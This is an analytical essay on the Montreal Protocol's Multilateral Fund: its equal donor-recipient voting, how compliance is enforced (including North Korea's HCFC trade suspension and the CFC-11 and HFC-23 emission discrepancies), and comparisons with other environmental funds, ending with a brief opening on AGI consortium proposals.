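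Donors lost some detail in exchange for this certainty. They can see whether a country has met its limit, which matters most, but they have more trouble following what each company did with its share. The arrangement seems reasonable for a country with good data and a competent ozone office, but it is riskier for one with two officials and an uncertain estimate of how much it uses.

### Votes, experts and agencies

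The political scientist Frank Biermann wrote two studies of the Fund that focus on the meaning of incremental costs. *Financing environmental policies in the South* examines the idea that donors should reimburse these costs in full. The later article, *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, is about "institutional learning". It traces how industrial and developing countries developed the concept of incremental costs and put it into practice, and draws five lessons for other environmental treaties, especially on climate change.

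Much of what happened was learning. Negotiators in 1990 could not have known what it would cost to convert a foam factory in Malaysia, or that small countries would need paid officials more than machinery. They agreed on a broad promise and left the Committee, where recipients had a veto, to correct the rules as evidence came in.

But the two groups had help with this. Kelly reports that when the Fund Secretariat reviewed proposals, it often reduced the amount requested because many of the costs were not incremental. The Secretariat and the agencies also helped the Committee work out the ceilings. A company in Thailand might therefore lose more money from an engineer in Montreal rejecting part of its claim than from anything its government conceded in a negotiation.

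The agencies influenced which companies got help. Until 2001, the World Bank had a target of 45 per cent of the money for investment projects, UNDP 30 per cent and UNIDO 25 per cent. For years, each also received a fee of about 13 per cent of a project's value, so it had a reason to find large projects quickly. Kelly concludes that competition between agencies and the interests of individual companies seemed to drive the choice of projects more than thorough cost analysis.

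There is also evidence that the agencies had less influence over prices. A 1995 evaluation by COWIconsult, a Danish consultancy, compared projects by the World Bank, UNDP and UNIDO in three industries. After allowing for project size, it found no significant difference between the agencies in cost per kilogram. Larger differences would have been likely if the agencies had been setting prices.

The voting rule seems to have mattered most where donors and recipients plainly wanted different things. Engineers could work out the price of a charging machine, but they had no technical reason to prefer grants to loans or to exclude foreign owners. Recipients kept the Fund giving grants for decades against donors' wishes, and donors kept it from paying for the foreign-owned share of a company. Within those limits, the Secretariat and the agencies probably affected an ordinary grant more than the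 voting rule did.

A recipient state's only formal way to challenge a refusal is to ask the Executive Committee to review it, which the terms of reference that UNEP publishes allow if the agreed incremental costs are below US$500,000. Such a review would be a useful check on an agency or the Secretariat, but it is a weak check on the Committee, which now rules on many small projects itself and would be reviewing its own decision. To overturn a refusal, the country would need a consensus or, in a vote, the support of at least four donors, even if every recipient backed it.

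## How funding is tied to compliance

When a recipient state exceeds its limits, the parties have to decide whether it broke its promise or whether donors gave too little help. Under paragraph 5 of Article 5, recipients' ability to comply depends on that help. Paragraphs 6 and 7 allow a recipient that has taken "all practicable steps" to comply to report a shortage of help. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties' next meeting, or for longer if the parties agree.

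The clause protecting recipients that report inadequate help is weaker than it first appears. The parties normally meet every year and decide whether the help was inadequate, so the protection can run out within twelve months. Recipients seem to have rarely invoked the clause formally. A government that did so would be accusing the donors whose money it needed, and it could usually get extra time through the ordinary compliance procedure.

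### Money in instalments

The Executive Committee ties money to restraint more directly through multi-year agreements with recipient governments. In the standard agreement for HCFCs, the government accepts a consumption limit for each year and the Committee sets a schedule of payments. Before each payment, the government must show that it has stayed within its limits and made enough progress with the work the Fund has already paid for, and it must submit a plan for the next stage. The Committee normally holds back about a tenth of the money for the last instalment.

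An independent auditor usually has to verify the consumption figures. For countries that consume very little, the Committee chooses a sample to audit each year. This saves money, but in any given year the Committee relies on most of these countries' own figures.

A country that exceeds its limit loses its right to receive the next payment on schedule. The Committee can restore the payment once the country has met its overdue obligations, and can deduct a penalty. Many agreements with small countries set the penalty at US$180 per kilogram of excess, weighted by harm to ozone. A kilogram of HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, does 5.5 per cent as much harm as a kilogram of CFC-11, so its penalty is US$9.90. If a country had a limit of 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and used 105, it could lose US$49,500.

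That rate is about twice what the Fund has usually paid small countries for each kilogram of HCFCs they stop using to service equipment. But the Committee can choose not to impose the penalty, and newer agreements cap it at the size of the instalment the country is requesting, so the threat weakens as the remaining payments shrink. After the last payment, the country must still meet its treaty limits, but the Committee has no money left to withhold under that agreement.

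Equal votes give donors an advantage when the Committee decides whether to release an instalment, because the money stays in the Fund if the two groups disagree. Four recipient members can block a penalty, but they cannot make the Committee release the money.

### The Implementation Committee

The treaty also has its own compliance procedure, in which donors and recipients do not have equal numbers of seats. Under UNEP's text of the procedure, the Meeting of the Parties elects ten parties to an Implementation Committee for two years, "based on equitable geographical distribution". Each of the five UN regional groups has two seats. Since most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America are recipients, donors are usually in the minority. In 2026, after the parties had settled the dispute over the Eastern European seat, the committee had three donor members (Azerbaijan, the Netherlands and Norway)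 and seven recipient members.

A case can begin when another party complains or when the Ozone Secretariat finds a problem in a country's yearly data. A country can also report itself if it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". The Implementation Committee looks for an amicable solution and makes a recommendation, but only the Meeting of the Parties can act on it. A country on the committee may not help write the recommendation in its own case. The Ozone Secretariat's agenda for the committee's seventy-fifth meeting includes a report from the Fund Secretariat, so members can find out whether a country is still waiting for money.

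The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* gives the parties three kinds of response to non-compliance. They can offer help, such as money, training or technology (A), issue a caution (B), or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals or to draw on the Fund (C). In practice, they often offer help and issue a caution in the same decision.

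| Step | Who decides | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an instalment | Executive Committee | Any four donors, any four recipients or any five members |
| Raise a possible breach in the data | Ozone Secretariat | No party |
| Recommend a response | Implementation Committee | A member that objects, since it works by consensus |
| Caution a country or suspend its rights | Meeting of the Parties | 66 parties, if all 197 vote |

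The double-majority rule does not cover decisions about compliance, because they neither change the chemical limits nor concern the running of the Fund. If put to a vote, such a decision would need the support of only two-thirds of the parties voting. The 147 recipient states could therefore defeat any sanction or, if every party voted, impose one over the opposition of all 50 donors. But the parties work by consensus, so even one determined government could hold up a decision.

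### How the parties treat a breach

The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) records that Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia exceeded their HFC limits in 2024, and that Tajikistan, which counts as a donor state, exceeded its limits in both 2023 and 2024. The parties declared all four countries in non-compliance but agreed that they should keep receiving international assistance as long as they cooperated.

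Saint Vincent's case also involved a delay in funding. It had submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2035, which the Implementation Committee considered a long time. But the Executive Committee had not yet approved the country's HFC plan, so the parties asked Saint Vincent to submit a new timetable after that approval. Saint Vincent did not have to invoke Article 5 for the parties to accept, in effect, that a small country could not be expected to set a date before it knew what funding it would get.

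The parties are lenient about deadlines but apply numerical limits strictly. When a delegate asked about marginal errors, the Ozone Secretariat replied that the Implementation Committee counted even a tiny excess as a breach.

A country can sometimes resolve an apparent breach by correcting its baseline. In 2025 the parties approved corrections for 11 countries, including Brazil, Morocco and Nigeria. These corrections may be fair, since a country that undercounted its imports in 2020 would otherwise have an impossibly low limit. But they also give governments a reason to look for unreported past imports that would raise their limits.

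The Implementation Committee has tried to prevent abuse of this system. Some countries had submitted "provisional" figures for their baseline years, which they could later change without the formal correction procedure. In 2025, the committee agreed that the Ozone Secretariat would stop treating any figures as provisional. The committee also found Armenia's evidence for a new HFC baseline insufficient, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *list of implementation committee recommendations*.

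Some cases last for years. In 2015, Libya agreed to a plan to cut its HCFC use. The parties closed its case in 2025, after it had returned to compliance and banned imports of air conditioners containing HCFCs.

### Compliance in numbers

The parties' phase-out of 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances does not include feedstock, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because the treaty's limits do not cover it. Some of it leaks. Lucy Carpenter, a co-chair of the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel, told the parties in 2025 that the panel's last assessment had estimated these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about five years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that she expected the next estimate to be higher.

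Recipient states have a very good record on reported HCFC use. In their 2025 decisions, the parties declared only one of the 147 recipients, North Korea, to be over its HCFC limits, although three recipients had not yet submitted figures for 2024. Late reporting is more common. Of the 198 parties, 170 met the September deadline that year, and 194 had reported by the end of October.

By a rough estimate, about 96 per cent of recipient states with HFC limits in force comply with them. Nineteen recipients were outside the HFC amendment in mid-2026, and up to ten of the others had a later schedule, which leaves about 120 with limits in force. EIA listed five recipients as over their limits.

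The amendment's limits bind only countries that have ratified it, so a high compliance rate partly depends on which countries have joined. By mid-November 2026, 176 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica. The African countries that had not were Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan.

The Ozone Secretariat reports that actual use of HFCs has also begun to fall, first in recipient states and then, in 2024, worldwide. This is encouraging, especially because many recipients' limits would have let them use more. But the data cover only a year or two, and the treaty may not be the only cause.

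### Suspending North Korea's trade

In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties. They had never used such a sanction before, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

The Fund had approved US$23.6 million to help North Korea comply with the Protocol. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* records that the country used 72.27 tonnes of HCFCs in 2019, weighted by their harm to ozone, when its limit was 70.2 tonnes. North Korea then agreed to a recovery plan that temporarily let it exceed the treaty's general limits but required it to go well below them in 2023.

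The table gives the later figures from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, in the same weighted tonnes.

| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

North Korea's excess in 2021 was trivial. It had promised to end production in 2023 but barely reduced it. By 2024 its consumption was 1.4 per cent over the limit, but its production was still 21 per cent over. It also ignored repeated requests for an explanation and a new plan, and the parties cautioned it three times. Its silence probably hurt it as much as the excess tonnage did, since the parties had kept helping countries that were further over their limits but replied to requests.

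North Korea had a partial excuse, because UN Security Council sanctions had kept some equipment for its Fund projects out of the country. In July 2019 the parties discussed the risk that it would miss its HCFC targets, according to IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Article 5 does not make clear how to treat a country when donors have provided money but sanctions have blocked some of the help.

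The decision passed with little discussion, and North Korea had no delegation at the meeting to object. One delegate called it a "clear escalation away from collaborative 'feel good' approaches to hard sanctions". The parties had issued their first caution about five years earlier, in 2020.

The sanction may bring North Korea's consumption within its limit, but not its production. In 2024 the country consumed almost 30 tonnes more than it produced, so it must have imported at least that much. Without imports, and with unchanged production, its consumption would fall to about 22 tonnes, below its 2025 limit, which works out at about 25 tonnes. But its production limit for 2025 is only about 9 tonnes, and cutting off trade does not stop domestic production. The result also depends on exporting countries enforcing the ban, particularly China, North Korea's main trading partner.

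The evidence of North Korea's non-compliance came from its own reports. The compliance procedure works well when a government admits to using too much of a controlled substance, but it is much weaker when the reported figures are wrong.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The best-known failure of reporting involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. China had closed its CFC plants with the Fund's money, and recipient states' deadline for phasing out CFCs passed in 2010. After that, the main source of CFC-11 emissions should have been old foam and equipment, which leak a little less each year.

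Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found in 2018 that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter. Reported production was close to zero, so someone was almost certainly making CFC-11 illegally.

Global measurements could not show where the extra CFC-11 came from, so researchers used frequent readings from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. By combining the readings with weather models, the researchers estimated in 2019 that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for roughly half of the global increase, and possibly more. Few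 stations could detect emissions from other likely regions, so the origin of the rest is less certain.

EIA's investigators spoke to Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, emissions from eastern China and worldwide had fallen back to about their earlier levels. Given that timing, enforcement probably ended most of the illegal use.

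The Fund's checks missed the illegal production. Auditors can confirm that a registered CFC plant has closed, but they are unlikely to find a small illegal one that the government does not know about or has not declared. After outsiders discovered the problem, the Executive Committee cut China's funding, so the link between money and compliance did have some effect. According to IISD, several parties complained in 2019 that CFC-11 had taken up an "inordinate amount of time".

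### The missing HFC-23

A similar discrepancy has lasted longer for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Factories produce it unintentionally when they make HCFC-22, much of which is used as feedstock. One tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost exactly the effect of all the HFC-134a that Induglob's refrigerator line in Ecuador used before the Fund paid to convert it.

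The Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy the HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable". It sets no limit in tonnes on each country's emissions, so a breach is harder to prove than one involving ordinary consumption. The table gives the figures the treaty's expert panels presented in 2025.

| HFC-23 in 2023 | Thousand tonnes |
|---|---|
| World emissions, from measurements of the air | 14.2 |
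| World emissions from known sources, after reported destruction | 1.6 to 3.7 |
| Unexplained emissions | 9.6 to 13.3 |
| Emissions from eastern China, from measurements of the air | 5.6 |
| Emissions reported for all of China | 0.9 |

The unexplained HFC-23 emissions warm the climate as much as 142 million to 197 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. China reported 79 per cent of all the HFC-23 that factories generated that year, but the difference between its measured and reported figures accounts for about 40 per cent of the unexplained emissions. The rest come from elsewhere or have no known location. Unexplained emissions have fallen since their peak of about 15,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year.

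One possible explanation is that some factories destroy less HFC-23 than they report. The gap widened between 2015 and 2018, just as a few recipient states reported destroying more. Companies had earned credits for destroying HFC-23 under a UN climate programme, but the market for those credits ended around 2015, which may have given factories less financial reason to run their incinerators. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel calls any such link speculative, and one delegate pointed out that the credits had disappeared over several years rather than all at once.

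China's delegates said they were working with scientists at home and abroad to find the sources, and asked what more they could do. They also asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions and why the United States had delayed publishing its data. According to preliminary American figures, the United States emitted about 400 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2021, far less than eastern China.

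Seeking consensus has slowed the parties' response. In November 2025 one delegation wanted more detail from the expert panels on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and the negotiators removed the wording. They also deleted a proposal to urge the Executive Committee to fund cuts in HFC-23 emissions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A year later the parties asked for more scientific analysis but only encouraged governments to share their data, as the Ozone Secretariat reports.

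Scientists found both the CFC-11 and the HFC-23 discrepancies by measuring the air. Equal votes on the Fund's committee help recipients influence the rules and the payments, but they do not help anyone discover what a factory emits. On-site checks for HFC-23 are difficult. The Scientific Assessment Panel had measured emissions at the fence of only one HCFC-22 factory, in the Netherlands, and knew of only about 20 suitable instruments in the world, most of them already in use for global monitoring.

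The Gosan station could detect emissions from eastern China without China's permission because it is downwind in another country. Many regions have no station in a similar position. Together, the regional estimates for 2023 account for only 43 per cent of global HFC-23 emissions.

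## Other funds, and how much of the success parity explains

Recipient states have had equal votes in the Fund from the start, and most have met their limits, but this does not show that the votes caused the compliance. Other environmental funds divide power between donors and recipients in different ways. Their records suggest that equal seats do not guarantee a fund that works well, and that donors will pay regularly into a fund that gives large contributors more votes. The ozone treaty also had several advantages unrelated to voting.

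### Who can block a decision

EIA's *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, a 2025 briefing for countries negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution, sets out the seats and voting rules of the main environmental funds. All of them try for consensus first. The table shows what happens if they can't reach it, and the smallest group that could then block a proposal if every member voted.

| Fund | Seats | Votes needed | Smallest blocking group |
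|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund (ozone) | 7 donors, 7 recipients | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group | Five members, or four from one group |
| Global Environment Facility | 16 developing, 14 developed, 2 from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 60 per cent of member countries and 60 per cent of contributions | 75 of 186 countries, or donors of more than 40 per cent of the money |
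| Green Climate Fund | 12 developed, 12 developing | Four-fifths, with fewer than four members of either group against | Five members, or four from one group |
| Adaptation Fund | 16, of which developing countries normally hold ten | Two-thirds | Six members |
| Loss and Damage Fund | 12 developed, 14 developing | Four-fifths | Six members |

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for work on climate change, biodiversity, chemicals and other environmental problems. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, and governments restructured it in 1994. According to Kelly's World Bank evaluation, the ozone Fund's structure influenced the GEF's design. The GEF's founding instrument (2023) also commits it to meeting "agreed incremental costs", and developing countries hold half the seats on its council.

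Seats matter less in a formal vote at the GEF, because each council member casts the votes of the countries it represents. Recipients can block a proposal through their numbers and donors through their money, so both sides have a veto, as they do in the ozone Fund. On the ozone Committee, Lithuania's vote counts as much as that of the United States, but at the GEF a handful of the largest contributors could probably block a proposal by themselves, and small donors would have little influence over them. The GEF's voting formula counts everything a country has ever given, so a large donor that stopped paying would lose its voting weight only slowly.

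Donors have paid into the GEF regularly on these terms, with a new round of funding every four years from 1998 to 2022 (Global Environment Facility, 2025). Stone's *Global Biodiversity Framework Fund* reports that member governments agreed to US$1.1 billion of new spending at the meeting where the GEF's new biodiversity fund got its own council. Kelly puts the GEF's spending in the early 2000s at US$388 million a year, more than twice the ozone Fund's US$159 million. The GEF covers many more problems, so it wasn't necessarily more generous to any one of them. But its record shows that a fund can raise money for decades without giving every donor the same vote.

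The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, gives recipients more power than the ozone Fund does. Its board has two members from each of the five UN regions, one from small island states, one from the least developed countries, two more from developed countries and two more from developing ones. Developing countries normally hold ten of the sixteen seats, one short of the eleven votes they would need to pass a proposal alone when every member is present. Some Eastern European countries also count as developing under the climate treaty, and one of them could provide the eleventh vote if it held a seat.

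That majority lets recipients decide how the board spends its money, but not how much it has. The World Bank sells carbon credits for the fund, which at first gave the fund an income independent of donors' budgets. The price of those credits collapsed in the early 2010s, and the fund has since relied mostly on voluntary contributions. It remains far smaller than the Green Climate Fund, where developing countries have only half the board seats.

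### Equal seats without a voting rule

The Green Climate Fund is the closest comparison with the ozone Fund because its board has equal numbers of developed and developing countries. Its 2011 founding rules required consensus and left the board to write a voting rule for cases where consensus failed, which it didn't do until 2019.

Until then, any of the 24 members could stop a decision. *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reports that the United States blocked a Chinese bid for a green development loan in October 2018. The board also repeatedly put off several policies because members could not agree. Members representing vulnerable communities joined rich countries in asking for a voting rule so that money would move faster, but emerging economies resisted. Developing countries as a group had as many seats as rich countries, but their interests still differed.

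The most detailed account of the Green Climate Fund's negotiations over voting is Bose's *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (2019), written for Third World Network, a campaign group usually sympathetic to developing countries. In 2014 developed countries wanted votes linked to contributions, and developing countries refused. The fund's *Decision-making Procedures for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015) shows that its staff had other options ready by June 2015. In 2018 a dispute over voting and other policies kept the board from agreeing on how to raise its next round of money. Developed countries then made their new contributions conditional on a voting rule.

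The board finally settled the matter in Songdo, South Korea, in July 2019. Its co-chairs, from Sudan and the United Kingdom, proposed requiring two-thirds of all votes and two-thirds of each group, so at least five members of one group would have had to object to block a decision. The United States wanted a threshold of 75 per cent overall, and Egypt wanted any three members of a group to be able to block a policy. Eight members negotiated through the night, and at 3 a.m. the board adopted a rule that made blocking easier than the co-chairs had proposed. A proposal needs four-fifths of the votes and fails if four members of either group vote against it.

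On both the Green Climate Fund's board and the ozone Committee, four members of the same group can block a decision. Four votes are a majority of each seven-member group on the Committee but only a third of each twelve-member group on the board, so the Green Climate Fund's veto is much easier to use. It is still hard to use for countries with few seats. Liberia's representative pointed out that the least developed countries had one seat on the board and would need three allies.

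The new rule also does not cover some of the most disputed subjects. The board cannot vote to exclude particular developing countries from a type of finance, to let donors restrict their money to certain regions or industries, or to change the voting rule itself, so one member can still block any of these decisions. The Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019) confirms that the board may vote only as a last resort.

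The co-chairs decide when members have exhausted all efforts at consensus. If a member objects, the board votes on that question, again with a four-fifths threshold. This is clearer than the ozone Committee's rules, which contain no test, but it also gives members another decision to dispute. Third World Network reports that in 2021 board members disagreed over whether consensus had failed on a framework for measuring the fund's results, and settled the dispute on the last day.

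The board was slow to agree on policies, but it still approved large sums. The Songdo meeting also approved US$267 million for ten projects, which brought the total to US$5.23 billion for 111 projects, according to DevelopmentAid's *Green Climate Fund Board approves USD 267 million for climate action*. The ozone Fund approved less than that in its first 34 years, so the Green Climate Fund would be the more successful of the two if success meant only approving large sums.

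Those figures also suggest why the Green Climate Fund's board argued more. Its average project cost about US$47 million, compared with about US$0.4 million for the ozone Fund, so each decision involved more money and was harder to settle by applying a price per kilogram. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) describes a long discussion of a US$20 million project for women farmers in Ghana. The African Development Bank had asked for US$18.5 million of this as a loan. Members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why poor women should have to borrow, while Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom questioned whether the board could change the terms without Ghana's consent. The board approved the project and said the grant could increase later. Donors and recipients on the ozone Committee had the same disagreement over loans, but the Committee could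 keep giving grants while they argued.

The Green Climate Fund's experience is good evidence that equal seats alone do not make a board quick or harmonious. It is weaker evidence about the ozone Fund, which combined equal seats with a voting rule from the beginning. EIA calls votes "an essential driver of consensus" even though they are rare, and the Green Climate Fund's long deadlock fits that argument. But climate finance also involves larger sums and deeper disagreements, so the lack of a voting rule may not have been the main cause of the deadlock.

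### What the evaluators looked at

The independent evaluations of the ozone Fund praise how it works, but they provide little direct evidence about equal votes.

UNEP's *Study on the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (1995) examined the Fund's institutions, agencies and cost-effectiveness, and led to a list of 21 actions. UNEP records that COWIconsult wrote it with the Canadian firm Goss Gilroy. The study came out four years before recipients had to freeze their CFC use, too early to show whether the Fund's design would lead to compliance.

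Equal votes had not satisfied recipients by then. When the parties met in Geneva that August to review the Fund, China and the Group of 77 said they would not discuss new limits until donors had dealt with the shortage of money and the slow transfer of technology, according to UNEP's *Report Of The Twelfth Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* (1995).

The next evaluation, by the American firm ICF Consulting, was more systematic. UNEP's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004) summarises it. ICF interviewed people involved with the Fund, studied a sample of recipient countries and used its own judgement to grade 23 areas of work from one to five. Seven of these concerned the Committee's decisions, including its review of projects and its use of subcommittees, but none concerned the division of seats or the voting rule.

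ICF found that the Committee had consistently focused on compliance and had enough information to make decisions. It also found that recipient members were less familiar with the Fund's financial information, and that new members had trouble learning the precedents that decided many cases. This is an important limit on equal votes, because a recipient that joins the Committee for one year may face American and Japanese delegations that have dealt with the same issues for decades. ICF recommended a short guide for new members, which seems a small remedy for this difference in experience.

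ICF International evaluated the Fund again in 2012, this time under a steering panel of four donor states and four recipient states. Its *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* draws on the Fund's project database and interviews with 16 recipients, nine donors and the four agencies. ICF called the project approval procedures "effective, transparent, and generally efficient". Projects took an average of 31 months instead of the planned 20, but they removed slightly more of the chemicals than planned and cost slightly less per kilogram. ICF concluded that other environmental treaties might be able to copy the Fund's model, but did not isolate the voting rule as a reason for the Fund's success. UNEP records that the parties noted the evaluation "with appreciation" and called the Fund efficient and effective.

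The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN) carried out the most recent of these reviews in 2019. Its members were 19 countries that fund international organisations, 17 of them donors under the ozone treaty. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) is based on 64 documents, interviews with staff and a survey of partners in 26 countries. It calls the Fund's organisation "effective and enduring" and credits the Fund with negotiating detailed rules between parties with very different priorities. Donors had reason to dislike sharing control of their money, so their approval is fairly persuasive. MOPAN also criticised the Fund for onerous reporting, documents that were hard for outsiders to follow, and internal evaluations that were not challenging enough.

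Kelly, whose team attended a Committee meeting in April 2003, gives equal representation the most credit. In Kelly's view, balanced seats and decisions by consensus created a partnership "based on equality, not dependence". But Kelly also calls the Fund's clear and narrow focus a key factor in its success. All these reviews examined one fund with one voting rule, so they could describe how it worked but not measure how much the rule contributed.

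### An unusually favourable problem

Supporters of the ozone treaty usually credit its success to several causes. *Financing for Climate* (2024), by the G-24, a group of developing countries that works on international finance, lists the governance structure among the treaty's lessons but also notes that the treaty paid nearly all of developing countries' net costs. IISD reported that participants at the parties' 2012 meeting credited science, different duties for rich and poor countries, the Fund's money and precise deadlines.

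DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that ozone depletion was an easier problem than most. The chemicals were few, mostly artificial and used for a limited range of purposes. The rich countries that worried most about ozone loss had also caused most of it, so they could begin by regulating their own companies. Climate change is harder on both counts, because greenhouse gases come from far more activities, and the countries that worry most are often not the ones that emit most.

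Equal voting can explain, at most, the part of the phase-out that took place in recipient states. Donor states had been the largest users of CFCs, and nearly all had phased them out by 1996 without receiving anything from the Fund. ICF International calculated that the Fund's projects removed about 256,000 tonnes of consumption up to 2011, weighted by harm to ozone. That is roughly a quarter of the world's annual CFC use in the mid-1980s, even though it includes other chemicals.

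Cheap substitutes made that part easier, though DeSombre points out that, contrary to common belief, they were not ready when governments signed the treaty. DuPont, the largest American CFC maker, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when it expected regulation. In 1988, DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but companies could develop them because the treaty guaranteed a market. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, and by the mid-1990s the tax had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals.

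Recipients benefited from this because their limits began later. By the time they had to freeze CFC use in 1999, companies in donor states had been testing and improving the alternatives for a decade. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, a chapter in a report by the UN's climate science panel, says the phase-out was faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected in 1987. Lower costs would have helped recipients comply under almost any voting rule.

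Some of the companies that made CFCs also stood to gain from replacing them. American producers expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Those with substitutes to sell would get new customers abroad. DeSombre points out that much of the Fund's money then went on equipment, chemicals and expertise from donor states. This probably made it easier for donors to keep paying. Few oil companies could expect a similar advantage from ending the use of oil.

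The small number of producers also helped the Fund succeed. In 1998 India made about 16 per cent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and exported around 60 per cent of its output, according to a study that Kelly cites. Only China exported more. The Fund could therefore close much of the developing world's supply through agreements with two governments.

Clear targets made disputes easier to settle. The Committee could ask how many kilograms of controlled substances a project would eliminate and whether a country was within its limit. The Green Climate Fund, by contrast, was still arguing in 2021 over how to measure its results. The sums were also modest, as DeSombre notes, so donors could meet most of recipients' costs with an amount that would not cover much of the cost of climate policy.

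Trade restrictions also encouraged countries to join, but DeSombre thinks they were not enough to bring in China and India, which might have formed a separate trading bloc with other non-parties. DeSombre adds that the double-majority rule helped convince donors and recipients that the other group could not control the Fund. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what governments believed, and DeSombre does not show that any of them would have refused a different rule.

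A case from the 1990s shows that equal votes at least did not prevent the Fund from limiting what it paid for. In 1996 China asked the Fund to pay for converting a halon plant while China was building others, as the treaty allowed it to do. The Committee eventually ruled out this kind of funding. It had also refused to pay for plants built after August 1995, and it began to require countries seeking money to close or convert a production plant to show first that their overall consumption would fall. Four recipients could have blocked each of these restrictions. They may have accepted them because money for China's new plants would have come out of the same budget as their own projects.

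### Does a plastics treaty need its own fund?

Negotiators of a plastics treaty have argued over whether to copy the ozone Fund. According to EIA, they agreed that the treaty needed a way to finance its work, but not on whether to create a new fund. EIA wants a new fund under the direct authority of the treaty's members, as the ozone Fund is. Members could then change its priorities as they learned what worked.

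States that used an existing fund such as the GEF would also have to accept its board, voting rule and usual practices. The GEF takes guidance from six treaties, and its council turns that guidance into rules for projects. EIA thinks this raises the risk that the money will not match what a treaty needs. That worry is reasonable, though EIA had already taken a side.

EIA's own examples are part of the case against a new fund. A new fund needs legal status, a secretariat and someone to hold its money. The Green Climate Fund had no link to the UN or the World Bank that would have given its staff legal immunity, so it had to negotiate with countries one by one, which delayed its projects. The GEF already has offices, staff and regular donors. A government that wanted money to flow quickly could sensibly prefer the GEF, even if it liked the ozone Fund's voting rule better.

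Equal votes could help countries agree on a plastics fund, but they would not reproduce the conditions DeSombre describes. Plastics have many producers and thousands of uses, and many of their substitutes cost more or do other kinds of harm. A plastics fund that divided its seats the same way as the ozone Fund could still struggle to decide what to fund.

### How to isolate the effect of equal votes

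Equal votes probably made the ozone Fund's rules more acceptable to recipients and kept some of those rules closer to what they wanted. The comparison with other funds does not support a stronger claim. In particular, it does not show that recipients complied because they had half the seats, since cheaper substitutes, money and the trade ban also gave them reasons to comply.

The best available test may be the phase-out in Russia and other former communist countries. Many of them counted as donor states under the treaty, so they turned to the GEF for help. They were giving up the same chemicals as the Multilateral Fund's recipients, but with money from a fund with a different voting rule. Researchers could compare the cost per kilogram, the delays and the number of breaches. The early signs were poor. In 1995 the head of UNEP complained that the GEF's help had not fully arrived, and DeSombre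 reports that Russia needed extra time and was probably the source of many smuggled CFCs. But these countries' economies had just collapsed and they had no ten-year grace period, so a fair comparison would have to allow for both.

Seats on the ozone Committee rotate yearly, which allows another test. If a country received more money or faster approvals in the years when it had a seat, then the seat itself brought a benefit beyond that of having friendly neighbours on the Committee. However, this would measure the value of one seat, not the value of giving recipients as many seats as donors.

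The Green Climate Fund changed its voting rule in 2019 but kept its equal seats. Comparing how long policies took before and after the change could show whether a voting rule speeds up an evenly divided board. The pandemic began soon afterwards, which would complicate the result.

None of these tests would settle whether equal votes persuaded India and China to join the treaty. Historians would need the two governments' internal papers from 1990 to 1992 to answer that question. If those papers showed that ministers treated equal votes as a condition for joining, the case for parity would be much stronger.

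## What AGI consortium proposals offer non-members, and who would vote

Researchers have published several plans in which a few states would control AGI and others would accept limits in return for benefits. Many of the states accepting limits would sign the same agreement as the states in control, so they would be more like recipient states under the Montreal Protocol than complete outsiders. But none of the main plans gives them equal votes, and some leave open who would vote.

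### From nuclear energy to AI

Governments have exchanged technology for restraint before. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower said the United States would use its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and reduce the danger to global security. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes the speech as a model for AI, with the United States and its democratic allies in the lead.

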